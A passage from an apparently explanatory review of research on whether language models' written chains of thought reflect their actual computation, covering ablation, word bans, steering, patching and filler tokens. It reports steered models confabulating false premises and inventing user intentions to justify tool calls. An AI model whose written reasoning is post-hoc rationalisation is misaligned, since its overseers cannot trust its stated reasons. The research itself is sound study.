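| A random step that was not flagged | −0.021 |

Replacing a flagged step affected accuracy less than replacing an ordinary one, by a margin that is only just statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the model was actively ignoring the flagged steps, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Replacing an ordinary step also had little effect, lowering accuracy by only two percentage points. The rest of the chain was intact in every case, so the model could have found what it needed there.

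The average of −0.002 also combines effects in opposite directions. Replacing the flagged step lowered accuracy by 0.088 on PrOntoQA but raised it by 0.097 on a test of tracking shuffled objects. PrOntoQA puzzles use rare words and closely linked steps, so text that appears redundant under the logit lens may still contain information needed to reach the answer.

A truncation experiment in the same study supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Cutting the chain at a flagged step left accuracy 0.078 higher than cutting it at a random step. But the researchers always chose the flagged step where the answer's probability was highest, and a random cut could fall before the model had worked anything out. Compared with a cut one or two steps away, the advantage was only 0.028. This smaller advantage came mostly from tests with simple answers and disappeared on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

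A model can need the chain even when agreement in timing is poor. On ProsQA, where agreement was generally lowest, models scored close to zero when answering directly and above 94% after a CoT. Across the 35 combinations of model and test with direct answers, CoT helped more where agreement was lower (correlation −0.42), but this relationship disappeared without ProsQA.

### Does banning "wait" hurt?

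Experimenters can also interfere with reasoning by preventing the model from writing certain words. They set the probability of a word such as "wait" to zero, or close to it, so the model has to write something else. In June 2025, two research groups tried this and came to opposite conclusions.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, estimated how much the hidden state at each token had in common with the hidden state for the correct solution. The estimate jumped at no more than about 5% of tokens. The states at these peaks mostly corresponded to words such as "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore". Banning such words made reasoning models clearly worse at mathematics, while banning the same number of randomly chosen other tokens made little difference.

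In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) stopped a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from using eight expressions, including "wait", "hmm", "but" and "however". They report that its average accuracy on mathematics tests was 43.9% before the ban and 44.0% after, while its responses became 31% shorter. The six scores they list average 41.5% before and 40.9% after, but the change is small either way.

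*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a third study from the same month, tested larger models and got results similar to Ding's.

| Study | Model | Words banned | Accuracy without and with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Several reasoning models | Words at the peaks, such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait" | Clearly lower with the ban |
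| Ding and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "Wait", "hmm", "hold on", "okay", "alternatively", "maybe", "but", "however" | MATH-500: 79.2%, 77.7%; AIME 2024: 21.8%, 20.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | QwQ-32B | 17 words, including "wait", "but", "check" and "again" | AIME 2024: 73.3%, 71.3%; AIME 2025: 66.7%, 68.0% |

The studies probably disagree largely because they banned different words. "So" and "Therefore" introduce results, and a model that cannot write them may struggle to state its conclusions. Ding's and Wang's lists omit these words and mainly target expressions of doubt or a change of direction. The peaks that Qian and colleagues found also included punctuation marks and single characters, which they filtered out for a later experiment. If they banned any of these in the first experiment, they would have disrupted ordinary writing as well as reflection. Their comparison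 with random tokens would not reveal this unless the random tokens were equally common in the model's reasoning.

Limits on length also affect accuracy. Ding and colleagues stopped every response at 8,192 tokens, and responses to AIME problems averaged about 7,400, so many must have ended before the model gave an answer. With the ban, the share of failures they attributed to excessive reflection or running out of tokens fell from 86% to 37%. The shorter responses could have contained worse reasoning and still scored just as well, because more of them reached an answer. The token limit cannot explain the results with QwQ-32B, however, because Wang and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens and the model's AIME responses averaged 14,000 to 15,000.

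A model that cannot write "wait" can still reconsider its reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that a Qwen3-32B response under the ban still checked its work, though at fewer points. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) suppressed "wait" only where the model gave it a low probability, and reports that other words then introduced the reflections the model needed. So when a ban doesn't lower accuracy, the model may still need to reconsider its reasoning, even though it doesn't need a particular word to do so.

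The ban sometimes lowers accuracy. It reduced the accuracy of Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, from 34.8% to 27.5% on one difficult test. Suppressing all of the reasoning lowered accuracy far more. When Wang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B in the prompt that its thinking was already finished, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 81.3% to 25.3%, compared with 83.3% when they banned the words.

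No study has varied the list of words while keeping the models, tests and length limits the same, so these explanations are likely but not established.

### What else an edit changes

Deleting steps one at a time can hide the effect of redundant steps. In the chain "C = 3, B = 5", a model can find A without the first step, because B is enough, or without the second, by adding 2 to C and then 1. Deleting either step alone does not lower accuracy, so an experimenter might conclude that neither matters, even though deleting both could make the model fail. The effects of single deletions therefore do not add up to the effect of deleting the whole chain, as Garcia's results without the answer line also suggest. Testing groups of steps would help, but a chain of 20 sentences has more than a million possible groups.

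Replacing a true step with a false one removes correct information and adds misinformation. Testing neutral text in the same place separates the two effects. If accuracy is a with the true step, b with neutral text and c with the false step, then a − b is the accuracy lost to missing information and b − c is the accuracy lost to misinformation. One of Garcia's experiments suggests how large the second loss can be. On 200 problems, Qwen2.5-3B got 58% right when the chain had correct steps but no answer line. When an emphatic wrong answer line was added, the model gave that wrong answer 87% of the time, so it was right at most 13% of the time. The false line therefore lowered accuracy by at least 45 percentage points, even though no true line was removed.

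Edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write, and even a single unusual word can change what follows. Ding and colleagues inserted one "wait" into each of 100 responses that contained none. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold. An inserted sentence could likewise make a model express doubt or correct itself, whatever the sentence says. The stray minus signs in Garcia's experiment show that even a bland replacement can have this effect.

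Resampling avoids much of this problem because the model writes the replacement. The experimenter has the model continue many times from just before a sentence and many times from just after it. The effect of the sentence is the difference between the two sets of final answers. The first set has to exclude continuations that restate the original sentence, because including them would make the sentence seem to matter less than it does.

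Redundancy is still a problem because a model that skips a step at one point may write it a few sentences later. The experimenter can discard those continuations too, but the ones that remain may be unusual. Each resampled chain also differs from the original in everything after the sentence, so resampling measures the sentence's total effect, including its influence on later text. It cannot show whether the model still used that sentence directly when it gave its answer.

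## Do the hidden states that predict the answer also cause it?

A probe may predict a model's answer from a pattern in the hidden states that the model never uses. To test whether the pattern affects the answer, researchers change the hidden states while the model runs and keep the question the same. They either add a chosen direction to the states (steering) or copy a state from one run into another (activation patching).

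### Steering and patching, step by step

To steer a yes/no answer, researchers can reuse the direction of a probe built from the average hidden states before "yes" and "no" answers:

w = μ_yes − μ_no.

They then give the model new questions and add a multiple of w to its hidden states at the layer that w came from:

x̃ = x + αw.

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". If the answers change, the direction may affect the model's choice, but a large enough push in any direction can also change answers by disrupting the model. A model that was only guessing would flip about half of its yes/no answers. Researchers therefore repeat the test with a random vector of the same length as w and at right angles to it. They can also try a direction that encodes something unrelated to the question.

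Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe patching as overwriting one state of a target run, at layer l and position j, with a saved state from position i of a source run:

h_target(l, j) ← h_source(l, i).

When a hidden state is copied from one run of a model into another, the layers above work from the copied state. For example, copying states from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" locates where the model represents the landmark, because the prompts differ only in the landmark. A run with a chain of thought differs from a run without one in at least two ways, because it contains intermediate results and follows an instruction to reason in steps. A state copied between these runs could carry information about either difference.

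Copying a hidden state from a successful run into a failing one tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer. Copying the failing run's state into the successful run tests whether the successful run needs its original state. The results can differ because a state may be enough to restore the answer but not needed if other states carry the same information.

*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) describes a test of need for written reasoning. It copies states from a run without a chain into the positions of the chain and measures

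drop = max(0, log P(answer, intact run) − log P(answer, patched run)).

The formula sets negative values to zero, so random variation alone produces a positive average. The method therefore also patches the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the chain as a placebo.

Steering and patching can both produce hidden states that never arise in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common kinds of intervention produced hidden states unlike the model's natural ones. Such states can activate pathways that are normally dormant, and the model may then behave as the researcher predicted, but for a different reason. Some differences from the natural states are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute.

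### Steering yes/no answers

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso combined probes with steering. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes/no question. The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about sports was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from a description of how objects were ordered.

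The table gives the range across the five models. AUC is a ranking score for probes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last two columns show how often the answer changed when the researchers replaced the chain with "..." or with a misleading version.

| Task | Probe AUC before reasoning | Accuracy gained from reasoning (points) | Changed by "..." | Changed by misleading chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
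| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10.4 to 11.8 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1.4 to 2.6 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | 7.4 to 11.2 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | −0.2 to 24.2 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

The probes did best on the two tasks where reasoning helped least on average. They did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%.

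In the steering test, the researchers pushed a model towards the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly. They increased α in steps of two, up to 20 or until they could no longer read an answer from the responses. For every model and task, the probe's direction flipped more answers than random directions did. The difference was largest for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, mainly because random pushes affected these larger models less. In the other models, strong random pushes generally flipped about half of the answers, as guessing would.

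*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an abstract of the same work by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, reports that steering flipped over 50% of answers. For yes/no questions, that figure means little without the random control. The control is not exactly matched, since it included questions the model originally got wrong. If wrong answers are less stable, including them would make the control look stronger and the real effect look smaller.

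Steering usually changed the reasoning as well as the answer. One steered model called Lionel Messi a basketball player, a false premise that supported its wrong conclusion. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases the premises were true but did not support the conclusion. Gemma 2 2B, for example, wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

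The researchers argue that confabulation shows intact reasoning, because a model has to choose false premises that fit its conclusion. But many of the steered responses were less orderly than this. GPT-5-mini, which served as the judge, classified a random sample of 200 as follows:

| Reasoning after steering | Responses |
|---|---|
| False premises, conclusion follows | 47 |
| True premises, conclusion does not follow | 40 |
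| False premises, conclusion does not follow | 108 |
| Sound | 5 |

When the judge classified the same responses again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. Over half of the sample had both faults, and this share tended to rise with stronger steering. Some of the flips may therefore come from damaged reasoning, but damage alone doesn't explain why the probe's direction did better than random ones.

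A more serious limitation is that the researchers calculated w from the states at the colon of "Let's think step by step:" but added it at every token after the prompt, including those that state the answer. The state at the colon stayed the same. Steering could have made the word for the wrong answer more likely just as the model was about to write it, which would explain the response about limes. It could also have changed what the model recalled about Messi while writing, and the false premise could then have led to the answer. Neither explanation requires the model to have decided before reasoning. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not establish whether steering changes an earlier commitment.

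### Removing the chain and replacing it

Replacing the written reasoning with "..." changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The exceptions were two models on sports questions. The researchers take this as direct evidence that the models had formed their answers before writing the reasoning.

The model may not have had the answer at the colon, because it runs a new forward pass to answer after "..." and can work out the answer from the question then. On logical deduction, "..." changed at most 2% of answers for three of the five models, although their probes reached an AUC of only about 0.7. Those models could evidently answer without their own chains even when the probe could not predict the answer well. The test may also have been easier than ordinary direct answering, because the worked examples in the prompt still contained reasoning. It covered only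 questions that the model had got right, 50 for each combination.

For the misleading chains, GPT-5 made small edits to the model's own reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. These chains changed 52% to 78% of answers about anachronisms, a task where probes were nearly perfect and reasoning helped little on average. So even when a probe can read the answer before the model reasons, and the model can produce that answer without reasoning, it may still switch if the text implies the opposite. When the chain is just "...", it contains no argument against the model's first answer.

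### Reasoning models and tool calls

The results were weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. Probes on its hidden states exceeded an AUC of 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task, steering had a negligible effect compared with steering in random directions. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the chain of thought and depend more on its tokens, because their training rewards useful reasoning.

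The steering method may also have been a poor fit for GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left it out of their own steering tests in *Therefore I am. I Think* because they thought its design needed a different technique.

They instead steered two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a software tool or reply in words. On both sets of requests, a linear probe predicted this decision before the first reasoning token, with an AUC above 0.90 for each model. At the greatest strengths tested, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the set of requests and whether the steering was toward or away from a tool call. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true/false task reversed none.

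When steering changed the model's decision, its reasoning often justified the new one. A user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play songs. With steering, it decided that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. On one set of requests, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of them, they judged that the model had invented facts, settings or intentions to support the call.

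These experiments have the same problem of position, because the researchers steered every generated token as well as the prompt. This seems to matter in Qwen3-4B, where the strongest push towards a tool call changed 62% and 53% of decisions on the two sets of requests with reasoning mode on, but only 29% and 27% with it off. If steering acted only on a decision the model had already made, reasoning would have no obvious reason to roughly double the effect. A longer response gives steering more tokens to act on, and each altered sentence can influence the next.

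### Copying one state out of a chain

Patching can change a single hidden state instead of steering the whole response. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B twice on each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the final number. They then copied one hidden state from the chain of thought to the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

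LLaMA solved 84.6% of the problems with a chain of thought and 8.7% without one. At least one copied hidden state led to the right answer on 99.5% of the problems for LLaMA and 99.7% for Qwen. LLaMA had got 211 of the problems wrong in the run that supplied the states, and patching produced the right answer for all but six of these.

However, the researchers tried every token of the chain at about half of the layers, which is around 2,700 attempts per problem for chains of about 170 tokens. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, that many attempts would also produce at least one success on about 99.5% of problems. The actual success rate per attempt was much higher, between 18% and 33% for LLaMA depending on the layer. The patches therefore did have a substantial effect, but the headline figure is almost no help in judging its size.

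What the model wrote after a patch is more informative. The table gives results for LLaMA.

| Output after the patch | Success rate | Share of patches from the first quarter of the chain | Share from the last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 62.5% | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Equations only | 51.8% | 19.5% | 15.3% |
| One short step | 36.6% | 8.6% | 5.9% |
| Immediate answer | 10.8% | 32.9% | 48.6% |

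With a patch, the model's immediate answers were right barely more often than the 8.7% it achieved without one. Most of the benefit came when the copied state made the model write out its reasoning again, despite the instruction not to show steps. Even patches from the last quarter of the chain, by which point much of the calculation was finished, produced correct immediate answers only 15.3% of the time.

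In one problem, a plane travels 1,200 miles in 3 hours, and the question asks how many more hours it needs to travel another 2,000 miles. The original chain reached the correct answer of 5 hours, then wrongly subtracted 3. After the researchers copied the state at the word "Rate" into the direct run, the model wrote out the speed and the time again and stopped at 5. Because the model repeated the calculation in text, the copied state did not simply make it output a stored answer.

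States from early in the chain worked best when the model had room to write. The best combination of layer and relative position in the first quarter recovered up to 80% of problems, compared with at most 24% for any later quarter. When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, the last quarter did best, but only after a search over 50 or more locations. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that early states contain concentrated information about how to solve the problem. Those states may instead carry little more than the instruction to reason step by step, which would be enough to restart the chain.

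As a control, the researchers replaced the copied states with random vectors of the same length. Only 20.7% of the patches that had worked still did, so most of them depended on the direction of the copied state. But a random vector contains neither a solution nor an instruction to reason, so this result is consistent with both explanations. The researchers also ran the control only on patches that had already succeeded, because random vectors might turn some failures into successes by chance. But we can't judge the 99.5% figure without knowing how many problems would have at least one success after 2,700 random attempts.

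Copying in a state from another question's chain is a better test of whether the state carries the solution. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, ran a similar test on the outputs of selected attention heads. Outputs from the same question's chain moved the model's prediction furthest towards the one it made after reasoning. Outputs from another question's chain moved it less far in that direction, and random values did not move it that way. At least part of the effect therefore did not depend on the problem's own numbers. The experiment used 32 word problems and one model with 0.5 billion parameters, so it is only a first indication of what larger models do.

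### Directions built with the right answer

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a follow-up by Mehrafarin and Konstas, extends the patching to 25 tasks, including logic, arithmetic and general knowledge. For each question, the researchers copied every state of the chain, one at a time, into the direct-answer run. They called a state "recovering" if the model then gave the right answer and "failed" if it did not. From the averages of the two groups, c⁺ and c⁻, they calculated a direction for that question:

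d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻.

They then rotated the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt, z, towards d without changing its length:

z ← ‖z‖ × \[sin((1 − t)θ) ẑ + sin(tθ) d̂\] / sin θ,

where θ is the angle between z and d, ẑ and d̂ are the same two vectors scaled to length 1, and t is the fraction of the angle to turn through. At t = 1, the state points exactly along d. The researchers did this once, before the model generated anything.

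| Condition | LLaMA 3.1 8B accuracy (tokens) | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% (1) | 52% (1) |
| Chain of thought | 69% (197) | 77% (245) |
| Question's own direction | 85% (19) | 86% (19) |
| Average of the question's failed states | 9% (4) | 16% (6) |
| Direction averaged over the task | 46% (8) | 50% (15) |

With these directions, the models answered more accurately than with a full chain and used about a tenth of the tokens. They also correctly answered 64% (LLaMA) and 70% (Qwen) of the questions they had missed both with and without a chain.

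This method can't answer new questions, because each direction depends on the question's finished chain and correct answer. The researchers classed a state as recovering if it led the model to that answer. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is B, the average of the recovering states could therefore encode little more than "output B".

The results on questions with two possible answers fit this explanation. On Boolean expressions, which are either true or false, LLaMA's accuracy was 100% with the question's direction and 7% with the average of its failed states. A signal with no information about the answer should have been right about half the time. Some of the failures may be responses without a readable answer, which also counted as wrong. The rotation took place at layer 29 of LLaMA's 32, which left very few layers to calculate anything before the first token. When the model replied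 in two or three tokens, the direction probably supplied most of the answer.

On arithmetic, the direction shortened the written reasoning but did not remove the need for it. With the direction, LLaMA used 39 tokens on GSM8K and 55 on multi-step arithmetic. In one problem, Ali has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100. The model gave 121 when it answered directly, but with the direction it wrote out the sum, "$21 + $50 = $71".

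A direction averaged over all the questions of a task did not improve mean accuracy, even on the questions used to compute the average. It did help both models on two tasks. LLaMA's accuracy rose from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on multi-step arithmetic, and Qwen made similar gains. Written steps help most on these tasks, so the shared part of the directions may trigger the model to show its work. The part specific to each question would then include the answer, or much of what determines it. The researchers also trained a model to predict each direction from the direct-answer prompt alone. The predicted directions left accuracy at the level of direct answering, so the researchers could not show that the prompt's hidden state already contained what the original directions added.

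### Was the answer available before the reasoning?

To show that an early answer causes the final one, an experiment has to take a signal from before the reasoning and change it only at that point. The steering studies take their signal from before the reasoning, and the patching studies come close to changing it only at that point.

| Study | Source of the signal | Where the researchers inserted it |
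|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | States before the reasoning | Every token after the prompt, including the answer |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | States before the reasoning | The prompt and every generated token |
| Mehrafarin and colleagues | One state from the question's own chain | End of a prompt that forbids reasoning |
| Mehrafarin and Konstas | Many states from that chain, sorted by the correct answer | End of a prompt that forbids reasoning |

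The rotation experiments show that a single change at the end of a prompt can determine a model's answer. It also avoids much of the damage that continuous steering can do. Repeating the full rotation at every generated token, using the average of the recovering states, reduced accuracy to 6%. In the yes/no tasks, a single change would mean adding the probe's direction once, at the colon, and then letting the model reason without further interference.

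Until someone does this, the evidence supports only a limited form of the claim, and only for some tasks. Before a model judges whether something is an anachronism or decides whether to call a tool, its hidden states contain a signal that strongly predicts its choice. Shifting the hidden states along the direction of that signal during the response can change the choice, so the direction has some causal effect. But it may represent only a general impression, such as "implausible", that the model uses again while it reasons, and a misleading chain of reasoning can override it.

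The evidence for an early answer is much weaker in multi-step problems. The early signal was weaker on logical deduction, and in Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, patching states in the question had little effect on the final answer. The GSM8K experiments used signals from inside the chain of thought, and most of the successful patches worked by making the model write out its calculation again.

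## How much can models do without readable steps?

A written chain of thought gives a model extra positions to compute in, more serial depth, and text that can guide later steps. To separate these benefits, researchers have replaced the chain with substitutes that provide only some of them, such as filler text, vectors that the network feeds back to itself, or reasoning unrelated to the question. They have also measured how well models answer without a chain or a substitute.

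### Pauses, dots and repeated questions

Goyal and colleagues gave models special pause tokens before the answer. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes such tokens as adding capacity for computation without the expressive power of a chain of thought. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that filler tokens can perform as well as written reasoning on certain tasks.

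Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found that three commercial models of that period, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, solved problems no better when they first produced filler such as "a b c d e". Lanham and colleagues also found no benefit from rows of dots. Pfau and colleagues warned that these results might not hold for larger models, and some larger models have since benefited from filler.

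In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), Greenblatt tested 17 models that had to reply with only a number. After each problem, the prompt either counted upwards ("Filler: 1 2 3 …") or repeated the problem several times. The table gives accuracy on 600 computer-generated arithmetic problems, each with six to eight whole numbers.

| Model | Direct answer | Problem given 10 times | Filler counting to 100 |
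|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |

Neither method measurably helped the weaker models. The first model to benefit was Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, so the ability had existed for well over a year before anyone reported it. Greenblatt thinks repeats start to help above a fairly sharp threshold of capability, and that the gain is roughly constant beyond it. Repeats made a model's time horizon about 1.3 times as long.

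The kind of filler made little difference. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45% with no filler, 51% with counting, 50% with dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum (placeholder Latin text). The prompt included an explanation that the filler gave the model extra space to process the problem. Removing that explanation, or describing the filler as a distraction, left the score about the same.

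Too much filler can lower accuracy. GPT-4.1's accuracy on arithmetic fell to 11.0% when the filler was a count to 1,000. Gemini 3 Pro lost 21 points with a count to 100, although repeats helped it more than they helped most models. This complicates ablation experiments, because filler can lower accuracy even when there was no reasoning chain to remove.

The gains are also small compared with those from written reasoning. With up to 12,000 reasoning tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems, so filler closed only about an eighth of the gap between answering directly and reasoning in writing. Both sets of problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt can't rule out that filler helps only with arithmetic.

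### Why filler adds no serial steps

One of the generated problems was

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)),

where // means "divide and round down". The left-hand bracket is 133 and depends on nothing else, so a network could work it out at one position while it multiplied −35 by 23 at another. The right-hand bracket needs four operations in order, which give −805, −27, 1,836 and −1,901. Only then can the network do the last subtraction and reach 2,034. Extra positions allow more of the independent work to happen at once, including the separate parts of a single multiplication, but five operations still have to follow one another.

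Every path from the question to the answer passes through each layer only once, however many filler tokens there are. Writing "−805" would return a result to the first layer, but a dot carries nothing back because it is the same whatever the network has computed. This is true even if the model generates the dots one at a time, so the theorem on content-free replacements covers filler too.

This holds only for filler that is fixed in advance. If a model chose between dots and dashes based on what it had computed, the sequence would encode those results, and the model would gain serial steps just as it does from words.

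The filler also has to come after the question because, as a comment on Redwood Research's blog points out, the hidden states of earlier tokens have no access to the problem. Repeating the question may have a further advantage. In the problem A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, the network processes the first "A = 1 + B" before it has any information about C. In a second copy, the same equation comes after the whole problem, so its hidden states can draw on all three equations. This may be why repeating the question helps some models that filler does not.

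Nobody has established what the network does with the extra positions. Another comment on Redwood's blog suggests that it takes something like an internal majority vote, with more positions allowing more parallel attempts at the answer.

### Internalised chains and reasoning in vectors

Deng and colleagues trained models to answer without a chain of steps that the models had first learned to write. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier version of this work that used distillation, which trains one model to reproduce what another computes, and a later version that gradually removed the written steps during training. In the small example, a model might first learn to write "C = 3, B = 5, A = 6", then "B = 5, A = 6", and finally just "A = 6", at which point it is answering directly. Learning to write the chain first has helped the model use its layers better, but the number of layers is unchanged.

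Coconut, a method by Hao and colleagues, lets a model reason in repeated steps without writing words. At each step, the model feeds its final-layer hidden state back in as the next input instead of converting it into a token. This vector can hold far more information than a single token, and each step adds a full forward pass of serial computation. Coconut has shown advantages on tasks that require planning, where the model seems to use these vectors to explore several possible routes at once instead of committing to one.

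Zhang and colleagues tested whether the vectors actually carry the reasoning steps they could carry. They trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a set of logic puzzles, to reason either in words or with five Coconut vectors. They then tested the models on MMLU and swapped the reasoning between questions, so that each model had to answer one question after the reasoning for a different one.

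| What the models exchanged | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chains | 62.8% to 75.2% | 23.7% to 43.4% | 52.8% to 74.9% |
| Vectors | 39.7% to 74.4% | 40.6% to 71.0% | 7.8% to 23.1% |

Giving each model the vectors from a different question changed its accuracy by at most 3.4 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are placeholders and that the underlying model answers without them.

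Testing on MMLU makes that conclusion less general, because models can often answer MMLU questions directly and the vectors may have had few steps to encode. The drop in accuracy from swapping written chains between questions probably overstates how much the models needed their reasoning. A finished chain usually states an answer, and a model that copied the letter from another question's chain would be right about a quarter of the time. Two of the four models scored close to that.

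In a second experiment, the researchers altered hidden states to change how models responded to harmful requests. Altering the states at written reasoning tokens succeeded in 50% and 58% of cases for two Llama models, compared with 5% and 0% for Coconut vectors. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two rates were nearly equal, at 12% and 10%. This experiment concerned the model's general attitude to a request, and a vector could have little influence on that attitude but still hold the intermediate results of a calculation.

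### When the vectors hold real steps

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task in which every intermediate value is known. It starts from s₁ = x₁ and continues with

sₜ = sₜ₋₁xₜ + 1 (mod 50),

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 7, 3 and 4, the intermediate value is 7 × 3 + 1 = 22, and the answer is 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves 39.

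CODI is a method in which one network learns to solve problems both with a written chain of reasoning and with a fixed number of vectors. Training rewards the right answer and also pushes the hidden state just before the answer to match the one the written chain produces. One study of CODI used a network with three layers and six vectors.

On the two-step problem, the researchers could decode the intermediate value at all six vectors, and the model depended on it. When they blocked the answer position from attending to the vectors and the markers on either side of them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. They also ran the model with a wrong second input and copied in states from a correct run. Depending on the layer, this restored the right answer up to 100% of the time at the marker before the first vector, about 80% at the first vector and about 70% at the second, but never at the later vectors.

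The failures at later positions do not prove that the model did not use those vectors, because the earlier ones still held the wrong value. In another test, the answer position could attend to only one source at a time, and any one of the first four vectors was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The intermediate value could already be decoded at the marker, before the network fed back any vectors. In this easy case, the vectors therefore seem to have mainly stored a result the network had computed in a single pass.

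The model formed both intermediate values in three-step problems, but with four or more steps, only the last one or two were reliably decodable. Liang and Pan attribute this to the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 gives the same result for 3 and 8, so later steps don't depend on which of them was the starting value. Three in five of the possible multipliers share a factor with 50 and lose information in this way. A model can therefore do quite well by using the last few inputs and skipping the early steps.

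When the researchers replaced 50 with a prime number, multiplying by anything except zero could be undone, and every input continued to affect the answer. Accuracy dropped and the intermediate values became hard or impossible to decode, although a model that worked through the steps in its vectors should have remained accurate. The researchers saw the same change in a second task, where they directly controlled how much information each step discarded.

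Feeding vectors back gives a network more serial depth, but training may not teach it to use that depth. The results come from a very small model, so they do not establish a limit for larger ones. But they show that the number of vectors is a poor guide to how many steps the model has carried out.

### Training on the wrong reasoning

In 2025, Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues found that replacing all of a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not lower its performance on a formal reasoning task, according to Quanta Magazine. They also found that a model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones and still reached the right solution.

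A model could be trained on examples that each contain a problem, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2", then the working for a different problem, then the correct answer to the first, 6. That working doesn't help the model find the 6, so training pushes it to get the answer from the equations. If it does as well as a model trained with matching working, then correct steps were not what made the matching working useful for that task. The matching working may have helped only through its format or length, or not at all.

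Content still matters in models that learned from meaningful reasoning. These models often follow the text, and Garcia's experiments and the exchanged chains on MMLU show how badly wrong text can mislead them. During training, a model learns to rely on its traces if they help and to ignore them if they never do. A trace unrelated to the problem amounts to filler unless the model hides useful information in its choice of words, so a model that succeeds with such filler must be able to do the task in a single pass. It will fail on tasks that need more sequential steps than one pass allows.

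Kambhampati thinks that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, and compares their traces to mumbling to jog one's memory. On this view, related words may help even if the trace doesn't record any steps. This fits the success of irrelevant traces, but it is harder to reconcile with the arithmetic experiments of Kudo and colleagues, in which changing the hidden states at one written result changed the next value as the calculation required. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who takes nearly the opposite view, told Quanta that the company's model reasons "like a human would".

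Quanta also describes a 2025 study in which researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models had minimal effect on the models' answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely lowered performance. Evidently, much of the text in a chain can be unnecessary even when the model still needs the chain as a whole.

### How well do models answer directly?

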